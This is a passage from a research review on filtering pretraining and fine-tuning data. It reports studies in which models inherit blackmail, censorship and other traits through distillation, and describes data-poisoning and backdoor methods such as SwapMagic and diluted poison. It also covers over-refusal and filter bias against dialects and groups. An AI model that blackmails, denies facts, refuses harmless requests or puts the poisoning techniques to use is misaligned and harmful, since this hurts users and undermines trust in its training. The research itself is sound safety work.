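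Baines and colleagues ran most of their experiments once, in a single invented setting, and they acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods. They also cite more encouraging work from Anthropic, in which documents about the principles its model Claude should follow improved behaviour in new agentic tests. The improvement could last through reinforcement learning. Later training may explain the difference, since Baines and colleagues found that documents worked well when that training supported them and poorly when even a little of it did not.

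Neither OpenAI nor Baines and colleagues repeated the filtering part of *Alignment Pretraining*, which would have required pretraining a large model from scratch. The fall in misaligned choices from 45% to 31% therefore comes from a single filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters, tested before any post-training.

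## Filtering the examples used in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data looks much easier to clean than a pretraining corpus, partly because there is much less of it. Even a judge model ten times the size of Olmo 3 could read all of Olmo 3's post-training data with about 2.5% of the pretraining compute. The examples also resemble the behaviour the developer wants, so a response that insults the user is easy to recognise.

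Several groups filtered fine-tuning data in 2026 and found that the finished model often still had a trait after they removed the examples that displayed it.

### What Gemini has learned by the end of supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first part of post-training, so filtering its examples would matter little if later stages determined a model's behaviour. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (June 2026) compares two versions each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. One version had only SFT after pretraining, and the other was the production version, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful and a coding task on which a model could cheat. The comparison also used 50,000 anonymised prompts from users.

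The two kinds of model scored similarly, so most of the safety-relevant traits that the team measured were already present after supervised fine-tuning. The team warned that this may not apply to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. One reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, in which case the result would be poor evidence about companies that rely on it more. Another asked how much of the effect came from pretraining, which the comparison can't show because it did not include the pretrained models before fine-tuning.

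### Seven reasons a filter might fail

In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026), Josh Engels and Neel Nanda considered seven possible reasons why a trait might survive filtering:

- The filter misses mild versions of the trait, and the model generalises from these to stronger ones.
- The responses pass on the trait through patterns unrelated to their meaning, which researchers call subliminal learning.
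- The model learns from the examples that it is Gemini, and takes on traits that it associated with Gemini during pretraining.
- The remaining responses still fit the character of an assistant with the trait, so the model adopts that whole character.
- The prompts rarely resemble the situations in which the trait appears, so the model falls back on habits from pretraining.
- The choice of prompts is itself harmful. A model trained only on trick questions might behave strangely even if every answer were perfect.
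- Pretraining has fixed the trait so firmly that no fine-tuning data would remove it.

The two explanations about character draw on the persona selection model. On this view, training favours the kind of assistant most likely to produce all the examples, and the model then acts like that assistant in new situations.

The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. To measure negative emotion, they repeatedly told the model it was wrong and had another model rate the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. To measure confusion about dates, they asked it to summarise 800 documents dated 2026 and counted how often it doubted that the year was 2026. To test for blackmail, they used a contrived scenario in which the model works as an email agent and can use information about an affair as leverage.

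### Changing the teacher

Supervised fine-tuning often involves distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's responses. The team used distillation to separate the effect of the responses from that of the prompts. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on several sets of responses to them. One set was the original responses from Olmo's data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the others.

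Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher, but not when the responses came from Olmo's data. The results with Kimi and GLM also matched how those teachers behaved. Because changing only the responses removed both traits, neither pretraining alone nor the prompts alone could have caused them. Subliminal learning was also unlikely, since it normally requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters, and the Gemini teacher and student did not.

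Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made little difference. The cause may therefore be Gemini's prompts or the responses to them. This difference between the traits is also evidence against the simplest form of the idea that the model learns it is Gemini and acquires all of Gemini's traits together.

The team then looked for the prompts that mattered most, which for date confusion were the 734 where either teacher's response mentioned a date. The table shows the results of treating these prompts differently from the rest.

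| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| Deleted, along with the prompts | Gemini's | Still present |

The pattern was the same for blackmail, using the 540 prompts for which either response involved role-play. In both cases, replacing 5% to 7% of the responses removed the trait, but deleting the same examples had almost no effect.

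Deleting an example stops it from training the model towards the trait, but the teacher's other responses may still do so, and deletion adds nothing to counteract them. Replacing the response trains the model to act differently in the situation where the trait would otherwise appear.

The role-play result also shows that it can be hard to know which examples to filter out. The team thinks Gemini blackmails in this scenario because it is inclined to play along with fiction. A filter that searched for threats would keep a harmless role-play about pirates, even though such examples may teach the model to play along. Using Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts also increased blackmail in a model otherwise trained on Olmo's responses. These prompts all came from a safety dataset, and at least one of the two teachers had refused each of them.

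Olmo almost never noticed that it could blackmail anyone, so its good score on blackmail probably reflects a lack of ability. However, the Gemini model trained on Olmo's responses noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the models trained on other responses, and when it did notice, it was the least likely to blackmail someone.

When the team mixed the two teachers' responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses, which suggests that many examples contribute a little. They could do so by containing mild versions of the trait or by making a certain kind of assistant more plausible, but none of these results shows which explanation is right.

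### A replication with open models

Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, repeated the blackmail experiment with models anyone can download. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed almost every time in the chosen version of the scenario, while the student, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, seldom did. Conmy fine-tuned the student on Gemma's responses to 20,000 of Olmo's prompts. A filter flagged 844 of these prompts (4.2%) as related to role-play, and Conmy either deleted them or had Qwen3.5-9B answer them instead.

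| Training data for the student | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None (the original Nemotron) | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's responses | 25.8% |
| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play prompts answered by Qwen | 8.7% |

The student in the first attempt, a pretrained Qwen model, almost never blackmailed after training. Whether a trait transfers therefore depends on the student as well as the teacher.

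Conmy tested whether a stricter filter would reduce the negative emotion a student model learned from its teacher, Gemma 3 27B. The first filter removed 1,011 of the teacher's 20,000 responses, those in which a judge model detected some negative emotion. The student then averaged 0.68 on the 10-point scale. Combining the verdicts of several judging runs raised the number of removed responses to 1,988, but the score fell only to 0.63, a difference within the variation between training runs. Most of the newly flagged responses showed very little emotion. The student's distress was much milder than the teacher's, though still greater than that of a comparison model trained on Llama's responses.

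Conmy also checked whether the student had become negative because it identified as Gemma. Deleting every response that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names stopped the student from identifying as Gemma, but it remained just as negative. This rules out the simplest version of that explanation for these two models.

### Subliminal learning

Filtering examples by meaning cannot remove a trait that their meaning doesn't convey. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In the experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers give the teacher an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and have it continue sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student on these sequences, which never mention cats. When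 asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers later reproduced it in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* points out that the effect occurs even when the student sees only the tokens the teacher chose, which look to a human reader like ordinary lists of numbers. The effect would be less surprising if the student learned from the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, because those probabilities contain much more information than the text.

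The clearest explanation applies when the teacher and student start from the same parameters. Suppose the teacher's training has moved its parameters by a small amount d. For any input x, this changes its output by approximately Jd, where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each parameter. If the student now takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, it moves by:

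student's step = η JᵀJd

Here η is the step size. The dot product of this step with d shows whether the step goes in the teacher's direction. It equals η‖Jd‖², which is never negative, so the student never moves away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the input is. If the two models had started from different parameters, each would have its own J, and this argument would not hold.

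In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah give an extreme example with small networks that classify handwritten digits. A student trained only on random noise can inherit its teacher's ability to recognise digits, provided both started with the same parameters. They note that earlier work proved this kind of transfer for a teacher with a small enough learning rate. Fine-tuning a language model on sampled text involves many larger steps, so the proof explains why the effect is possible but not how strong it will be.

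The condition suggests that developers could take the simple precaution of distilling from a teacher with a different starting point. This isn't always convenient, since a company may want to use an improved version of a model to train a fresh copy of the same one. The fine-tuning method may matter too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* links the effect to LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

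The precaution would not have prevented the transfers that Google DeepMind and Conmy observed, because their teachers and students already had different starting points. Something other than a shared starting point therefore seems to cause most of the practical problem with inherited traits.

### Emergent misalignment and tracing its source

In emergent misalignment, by contrast, the bad examples are easy to see. For example, a model fine-tuned on reckless financial advice may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to money. According to the persona selection model, this may happen because a generally careless or malicious assistant is a simpler explanation for the reckless advice than a decent assistant with one specific flaw.

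Filtering fine-tuning examples can work very well. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned a model on them. They then used several methods to trace the resulting bad behaviour to particular training examples.

One method uses gradients. In simplified form, the influence of training example z on behaviour q is:

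influence = gᵩᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

The vector g_z is the direction in which training on z pushes the parameters, and gᵩ is the direction that would make behaviour q more likely. H describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradients change as the parameters move. A positive result suggests that z encouraged the behaviour. For a model with n parameters, H has n² entries, far too many to calculate, so Rosser and Lee used an approximation called EK-FAC.

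Rosser and Lee also tried a probe on the model's activations and a method that looks for examples on which fine-tuning shifted the activations in the same way as it did for the bad behaviour. Finally, they had Gemini 3 Flash rate how much each example might encourage the behaviour. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples with the highest scores, retrained the model on the rest, and asked it eight questions 100 times each.

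| Method | Finance examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Gradients (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The judge found nearly all the finance examples, and the misconduct disappeared. The gradient method used the most computing hours but did little better than random removal. It found more finance examples than the method based on activation shifts, yet left twice as many misaligned answers. Perhaps the examples it missed were more influential, though chance differences between training runs could also have contributed.

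Half of this dataset was harmful, and all the harmful examples were about one subject. Someone who designs harmful data can make it much harder to detect. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026) that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor when mixed with clean data.

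### Ordinary habits are harder to trace

Rosser and Lee then applied the same methods to habits that a model picks up from a normal fine-tuning set. They fine-tuned the mid-trained version of Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples. They studied seven behaviours, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10% of examples that each method rated most responsible for a behaviour, and later the top 25%.

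Removing 10% of the data this way generally worked no better than removing random examples, except when the target behaviour was refusing harmful requests. Only about 0.2% of the documents combined the word "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet deleting 10% of the data did not make the model say any less often that feelings are valid. Removing bold formatting from the training data also did not reduce the share of answers that used bold.

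A further test suggests why. When Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems, most of the same habits appeared, including the tendency to present both sides. Olmo's mid-training data already contains instructions, reasoning and examples in the style of an assistant, so fine-tuning may bring out an assistant character and habits that the model has already learned. Filtering worked somewhat better when the researchers started from a version of Olmo that had not gone through mid-training, which supports this explanation.

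Refusal was different because training on coding problems did not produce it, but adding the examples most closely associated with refusal to the coding data did. The model therefore seems to have learned refusal from identifiable examples in the fine-tuning data, so careless filtering could remove it. For example, deleting every conversation that contains a harmful request would also delete the refusals the model learns from.

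These experiments used a small LoRA adapter and about 1% of Olmo's supervised fine-tuning data. Only 49% of the resulting model's answers counted as usable assistant replies, compared with 98% for the published model. Full fine-tuning might teach more of these habits directly and give a filter more to remove.

### Replacing examples instead of dropping them

Conmy's experiment on political censorship shows that a topic filter can achieve little when the unwanted behaviour comes from responses on other topics. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, actively denied about 44% of documented facts in a test on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. The student, Llama 3.2 3B, denied about 1% before training. Conmy trained it on Qwen's responses to 20,000 general prompts, after removing the only four examples that a classifier flagged as sensitive. After training, the student denied about 35% of the facts.

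Conmy then added 660 prompts about China to the 20,000 general ones. The student's denial rate rose to about 48% when Qwen answered the new prompts, and fell to about 5% when they were answered by Gemma 3 27B, which is more honest on these subjects. The added examples were only about 3% of the data, but they showed the student what to do in the situations where the problem occurred.

This fix requires the developer to know about the problem and find a teacher without it. Conmy describes it as playing whack-a-mole, because it corrects one behaviour without addressing why the others transfer. The replacement teacher may also have unwanted traits of its own.

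Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters* (November 2026), looked for ways to choose replacements automatically. Their dataset came from a teacher model with a hidden preference for one of four subjects: Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teacher answered ordinary prompts, and filters removed the obvious references to its preference. A student model trained on the remaining responses still learned the preference. Each of the 4,000 poisoned responses was paired with a clean response to the same prompt, so the researchers could compare deleting poisoned responses with replacing them.

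*Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary, reports that replacing responses generally worked better than deleting them. The next table shows how often students reportedly mentioned the teacher's preferred subject after the researchers replaced 1% of the poisoned responses.

| How the researchers chose the 1% | Mention rate |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
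| At random | 61% |
| Model judge | 54% |
| MAGIC, a tracing method | 37% |
| SwapMagic, a new method designed for replacement | 31% |

SwapMagic halved the mention rate by changing very little data. But the same method can help an attacker. When the researchers started with clean data and used SwapMagic to choose which half to replace with poisoned responses, the mention rate reached 66%, slightly higher than with the fully poisoned set. Replacing a randomly chosen half produced no mentions.

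The dataset suited the method unusually well because every bad response came with a clean alternative and the effects of changing the data were easy to estimate. Barlark reports that early attempts in more realistic settings failed and that the methods were expensive to run. Replacing 1% of the data is therefore not yet a practical way to remove an unknown trait from a commercial model.

The study also used a method called GradDiff to identify the hidden subjects without advance knowledge of them. The method found patterns such as British spelling, devotional language and Soviet history. This supports Conmy's earlier concern that the dataset's filters might have missed indirect associations, such as London with rain or fish and chips. Some apparently invisible transfer may come from clues that people could recognise if they knew what to look for.

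### Inoculation prompting and other alternatives

A developer can also leave an unwanted trait in the data and try to stop the model from learning it as a general habit. Inoculation prompting does this by asking for the trait during training. If some responses are too flattering, for example, the developer adds an instruction such as "Flatter the user" to the prompts for those responses, then removes it after training. The model can then learn to flatter when instructed rather than by default. The developer has to know about the trait and describe it accurately enough for the model to link the instruction to the behaviour.

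Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, compared this with three other methods in preference tuning. They begin with a standard result about the ideal outcome of such training:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The constant β controls how close the model must stay to its starting point. The reward combines everything that distinguishes preferred answers, including accidental features. If β is 1 and bold text adds 0.7 to the reward, training roughly doubles the probability of a bold answer relative to that of an equally good plain one, because exp(0.7) is about 2.

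Each method tries to keep the unwanted feature from influencing what the model learns. Token filtering excludes the parts of the text that express it. Reward shaping subtracts a detector's score for the feature from the reward. Activation steering shifts the model's internal activity towards the feature during training, to make the model less likely to learn it. Inoculation prompting does much the same with an instruction.

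Bhalla and colleagues first planted five traits in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by changing the responses for 5% of its training prompts. One trait was a habit of mentioning goblins, which the model did in about half of its answers to one set of prompts. The others were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoidance of conflict. They then tested the methods on formatting and on safety problems that came from Olmo's preference data.

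| Method | Planted traits | Excessive formatting | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Less reliable for broad traits | Among the best | Less consistent than reward shaping |
| Reward shaping | Effective | Among the best | Most consistent |
| Activation steering | Effective | Weaker | Needed a modified version |
| Inoculation prompting | Effective | Weaker | No consistent improvement |

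Filtering worked well on formatting because a few tokens produce bold text or an emoji, whereas overconfidence can be spread across an entire answer. However, the methods were often imprecise, and training against one kind of formatting also reduced others because the detectors tended to respond to decorative style in general. Detectors based on sparse autoencoders were more specific but removed less formatting overall.

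Bhalla and colleagues found pairs in real preference data in which the better-rated answer complied with an unsafe request. Training on this data made models more willing to comply with such requests. They tested remedies on four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and reward shaping most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can only prevent the data from teaching bad behaviour, whereas stronger reward shaping can push the model further in the desired direction.

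They had found these pairs by comparing the features of preferred and rejected answers before training. For features that occurred throughout the data, the comparison predicted the changes in the trained model with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect prediction. For behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58. A developer could use this comparison to decide what to fix before paying for a training run.

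Problems tied to particular prompts were also harder to fix. The researchers targeted flattery in answers about physics, questionable fan fiction, knowledge of test questions and invented links in answers on sensitive subjects. The best method for each reduced the problem on average, but only the fall in invented links was statistically significant. Preference tuning still strengthened the fan-fiction behaviour somewhat after the researchers filtered those examples out of the preference data. Olmo's supervised fine-tuning data contained a much larger group of similar examples, so the model had probably learned the behaviour before preference tuning began.

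## What filtering costs in coverage

Every filter removes some harmless text by mistake. These mistakes matter because they fall mostly on particular dialects, groups and subjects; losing a random few percent of a corpus of billions of documents would do little harm. A model trained on the filtered corpus may do worse with those people and subjects. Most studies measure only the text removed, because measuring the effect on a model means training one.

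### Why filters remove harmless text

The simplest filtering mistakes come from words that also have innocent uses. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the blocklist for the web corpus C4 was first made to keep a search engine from suggesting rude completions. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran this list on sentences that mention people by name, the most frequent match was "dick", which is also short for Richard. The most frequent matches for a second list, meant to catch hate speech, included "married to" and "of white".

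Blocklists also remove long documents more often than short ones, because a single listed word is enough to remove a document and a long one is more likely to contain such a word. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's blocklist removed about 8% of the documents that had passed the other filters, but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged roughly 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430.

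Classifiers make subtler mistakes, learned from their training examples. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) describe two causes. Annotators who don't know African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar, often mistake it for abuse. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in the toxic examples, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse.

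Scientific papers pose a similar problem, because a paper on making a vaccine and one on making a virus more dangerous use much of the same vocabulary.

### Dialect and the C4 blocklist

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that had gone through every filter except the blocklist. To estimate each document's variety of English, they used a model built from 60 million tweets and US census data on the places the tweets came from.

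| Most likely variety of English | Documents removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

They also sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Of the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were most strongly linked to removal. In samples of the removed documents, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the rest were documents the list was meant to remove, so unequal removal is not always a mistake.

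The dialect figures also need some caution. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same dialect model and asked three native speakers of African American English to check 1,054 texts from C4. The annotators found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the model gave a 50% to 60% probability of being in the dialect, but in only 23% of those to which it gave 90% or more. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Some of the 42% may therefore be such lists rather than everyday writing.

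The pattern extends beyond one blocklist. Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of web documents in African American and white mainstream English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American English documents. Most of the filters favoured transcripts of ordinary conversation over tweets or song lyrics, but these transcripts are rare online. The researchers therefore suspect that the choice of sources affects African American English's share of a corpus more than the choice of filter. That share was at most about 0.2% of documents in the 12 corpora they examined.

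Keeping more text in this dialect would not automatically represent its speakers well, because the annotators thought that about half of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to be by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating it in adverts.

### Whose writing passes a quality filter

Because quality filters remove so much text, their selection criteria have a large effect on coverage. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, which scores a page by how closely its wording resembles that of Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers and compared each school's average score with data about its area.

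Larger schools and schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, though each effect was modest. With other factors held equal, schools in an entirely urban county scored 6.9 percentage points above those in an entirely rural one. Scores rose by one point when local home values doubled, and by the same amount when the share of adults with degrees increased by 17 percentage points.

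The effects add up, though. The regression predicts a gap of about 11 points between a school in a fully urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $600,000, and one in a fully rural county, where 20% have degrees and the median home costs $150,000. But all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and an article's subject could matter more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food.

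A high score was also a poor indicator of other kinds of quality. The filter scored reliable and unreliable news sites about equally and rated Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry below fan fiction.

### Women and transgender people in recent audits

Stranisci and Hardmeier counted how often seven filters removed sentences that mention named people. In five samples from Common Crawl, all the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. The C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A fastText classifier removed only 0.9% and 0.3%, respectively.

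These differences hardly changed the make-up of the corpus. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before the C4 list was applied and 21.2% after. Some of the original imbalance may come from the databases used to identify people, which list more men. Part of the extra removal was intended, since among Western women the harm filters removed pornographic actors more often than any other occupation.

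*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's requests and answers. The table shows how often some of these systems flagged sentences mentioning each group, counting only sentences that at least one pretraining filter had flagged. Cisgender people are those who are not transgender.

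| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The 76.8% is the blocklist's share of the sentences about transgender people that at least one filter flagged, not of all such sentences. It therefore also depends on what the other three filters catch. If those filters rarely flag text about transgender people, the blocklist's share is higher as a result. To measure how often filters remove text about a group, researchers would have to include the sentences that no filter flagged.

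The most extreme result was for mentions of Central America. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of them and Llama Guard 95.9%, but a fastText classifier flagged 8.1%. The two high rates may mean that most of these mentions came from one kind of page, such as sexual adverts, rather than from general writing about the region.

Two linguistics students then annotated 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The team deliberately picked many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so this figure does not estimate how often filters are wrong. The students' most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it gave practical information. For example, the fastText classifier had flagged a description of how doctors examine a wart.

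### Languages other than English

All of these audits cover only English. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) notes that research on filtering focuses largely on English and that how well the methods transfer is unclear, especially for languages with little text online. It proposes a multilingual quality filter that needs few human labels. People rate a set of documents, which are translated into each target language, and large models are tested against those ratings to see how well they judge quality in each language. Small models, which need little enough compute to run on a whole corpus, are then trained on the large models' judgements. This method finds good text but does not measure whose text a harm filter removes.

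English pages from other parts of the world provide some indirect evidence. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten quality and language filters on the self-descriptions of 10.3 million websites. One widely used language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as those associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages included a translation or switched between languages, and others contained names that the detector mistook for another language. All four language detectors still gave Asian pages the lowest scores after Lucy and colleagues accounted for subject and length.

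A developer who reuses an English blocklist on other languages will also remove ordinary words. For example, "dick" means "thick" in German and "sex" means "six" in Swedish. These losses matter more in a language with less text, especially if the developer also gives it a lower sampling weight, as Reflection did with non-English web pages for Beam.

### Harm to the trained model

None of the audits above involved training a language model on the filtered text, so they show only what is missing from the corpus. Dodge and colleagues wrote that models trained without text from and about minorities will perform poorly on such text. The claim is plausible, but they did not test it.

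Xu and colleagues did measure harm to a model, but they studied ways to make an already trained model less toxic, not pretraining filters. They applied four methods to GPT-2. The method most like filtering trained the model further on comments that annotators had not labelled toxic. The other three used a toxicity classifier or a second language model to steer or select GPT-2's output.

They tested the models on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, versions of the same tweets in African American English, and tweets that mention minorities. Their measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

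perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

Welbl and colleagues also tested PPLM, which raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets mentioning minorities. With another method, GeDi, they varied the strength of the correction. The original model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English, and the gap widened as the correction became stronger. At the strongest setting shown, which is extreme, perplexity was almost 400 times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English.

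Crowdworkers also noticed the difference when they compared continuations from the corrected models with those from the original GPT-2. They chose GeDi's continuation as the more relevant one half as often for prompts in African American English as for prompts in white-aligned English.

The closest evidence on pretraining filters comes from Welbl and colleagues, whose less toxic models also lost coverage of minority dialects and of text about marginalised groups. Nobody appears to have measured how much the C4 blocklist itself harms speakers of African American English. Dodge and colleagues published C4 with and without the blocklist, so a team could train a small model on each version and compare the two models' losses on the dialect.

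### Ordinary biology and chemistry

Filters that target weapons knowledge are most likely to also remove ordinary biology and chemistry. Narrower filters can limit this loss. O'Brien and colleagues' models scored slightly better on general knowledge when a classifier restored the harmless mid-training documents that a blocklist had flagged. Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents can preserve still more of the surrounding science.

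Replacing the deleted documents with harmless biology also helps, but it restores the amount of biology and not necessarily its range. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 biology documents, 100 of them on virology, and a filter removes 80 of the virology documents, only 30 of which are dangerous. If the developer adds 80 documents on ecology, the corpus again has 1,000 biology documents, but only 20 are on virology. The model has lost 50 harmless virology documents, and a general biology test might not reveal the loss.

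Published tests are weakest at measuring this loss of coverage. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their ordinary biology scores, so those scores provide little evidence about whether a filtered model could still help a vaccine researcher. A developer could test for this with separate, harmless virology questions. It could also replace the filtered documents with virology documents that the classifier had passed, though these might teach the model some of the removed subject.

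### How OpenAI corrected DALL·E 2

The best-documented correction of a skewed filter comes from an image model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes the company's effort in 2022 to remove violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. OpenAI preferred losing harmless images to keeping harmful ones, because it is easier to teach a model more later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

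OpenAI tested the filters by training one version of GLIDE, an earlier image model, on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered one generated almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the dataset showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

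The company checked this quickly by counting words in the captions. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, there would now be about 91 uses of "woman" for every 100 of "man". That change seems too small to explain the images of chief executives on its own, so a count over the whole dataset can understate the effect on particular prompts.

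OpenAI then gave the remaining images different weights in training. It trained a classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets to estimate which dataset an image came from. The weight was:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. OpenAI's own illustration has equal numbers of cat and dog photos and a filter that removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Applying the formula to it gives:

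| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Share before filtering | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share after filtering | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| P(unfiltered), given the image | 3/7 | 3/5 |
| Weight | 3/4 | 3/2 |
| Share after weighting | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each remaining dog photo counts twice as much as each cat photo, which restores the original balance.

If the classifier learned exactly which images the filter removes, it would give every remaining image the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that could recognise broad categories but could not predict whether the filter would remove a particular image.

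The weights brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" to within 1% of their original values. After OpenAI trained the filtered model further with the weights, the model's images became much more like the unfiltered model's on the biased examples the company had found. OpenAI did not publish figures for the images.

The same formula would work for text, but weighting cannot bring back a kind of document that the filter has removed entirely. A very large weight acts like repeating the same few examples, which could lead the model to memorise them. The formula also doesn't correct bias in the original data, because it is meant only to restore the original balance.

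For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst categories, such as graphic sexualisation, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This kept more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. However, when prompts did not specify who should appear, the new model tended to draw people who looked white, young and female, so OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to describe a wider range of people.

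### Over-refusal in post-training

Post-training has a similar drawback, over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it looks harmful. In Reflection's tests, for example, Beam failed to answer almost one in five harmless requests. That figure isn't directly comparable to the share of harmless documents a filter removes, because removing a document may not noticeably affect any answer.

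Over-refusal is easier to notice and correct than gaps in the training data. A user who gets a refusal knows something went wrong and can rephrase the question, whereas a user whose dialect or subject is missing from the corpus just gets a worse answer. Developers can reduce over-refusal with more post-training, but restoring missing text takes further pretraining.

Over-refusal may also affect the same groups as filtering. In Stranisci and colleagues' audit, all three guardrails flagged sentences about women and transgender people more often than sentences about men and cisgender people. The audit tested the guardrails on web text that filters had already flagged, not on users' requests, so the rates don't show how often a chatbot would refuse. But a developer who uses both a filter and a guardrail could remove text about a group from training and then block harmless questions about it.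 Filtering can also cause over-refusal, as it did in Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model.

### Checking a filter before training

A developer can look for uneven removal before paying for a training run:

1. **Choose what to compare.** List the dialects, groups, languages and neighbouring sciences that the filter might affect. For each one, collect harmless documents and have people who know the dialect or subject confirm that they are harmless.
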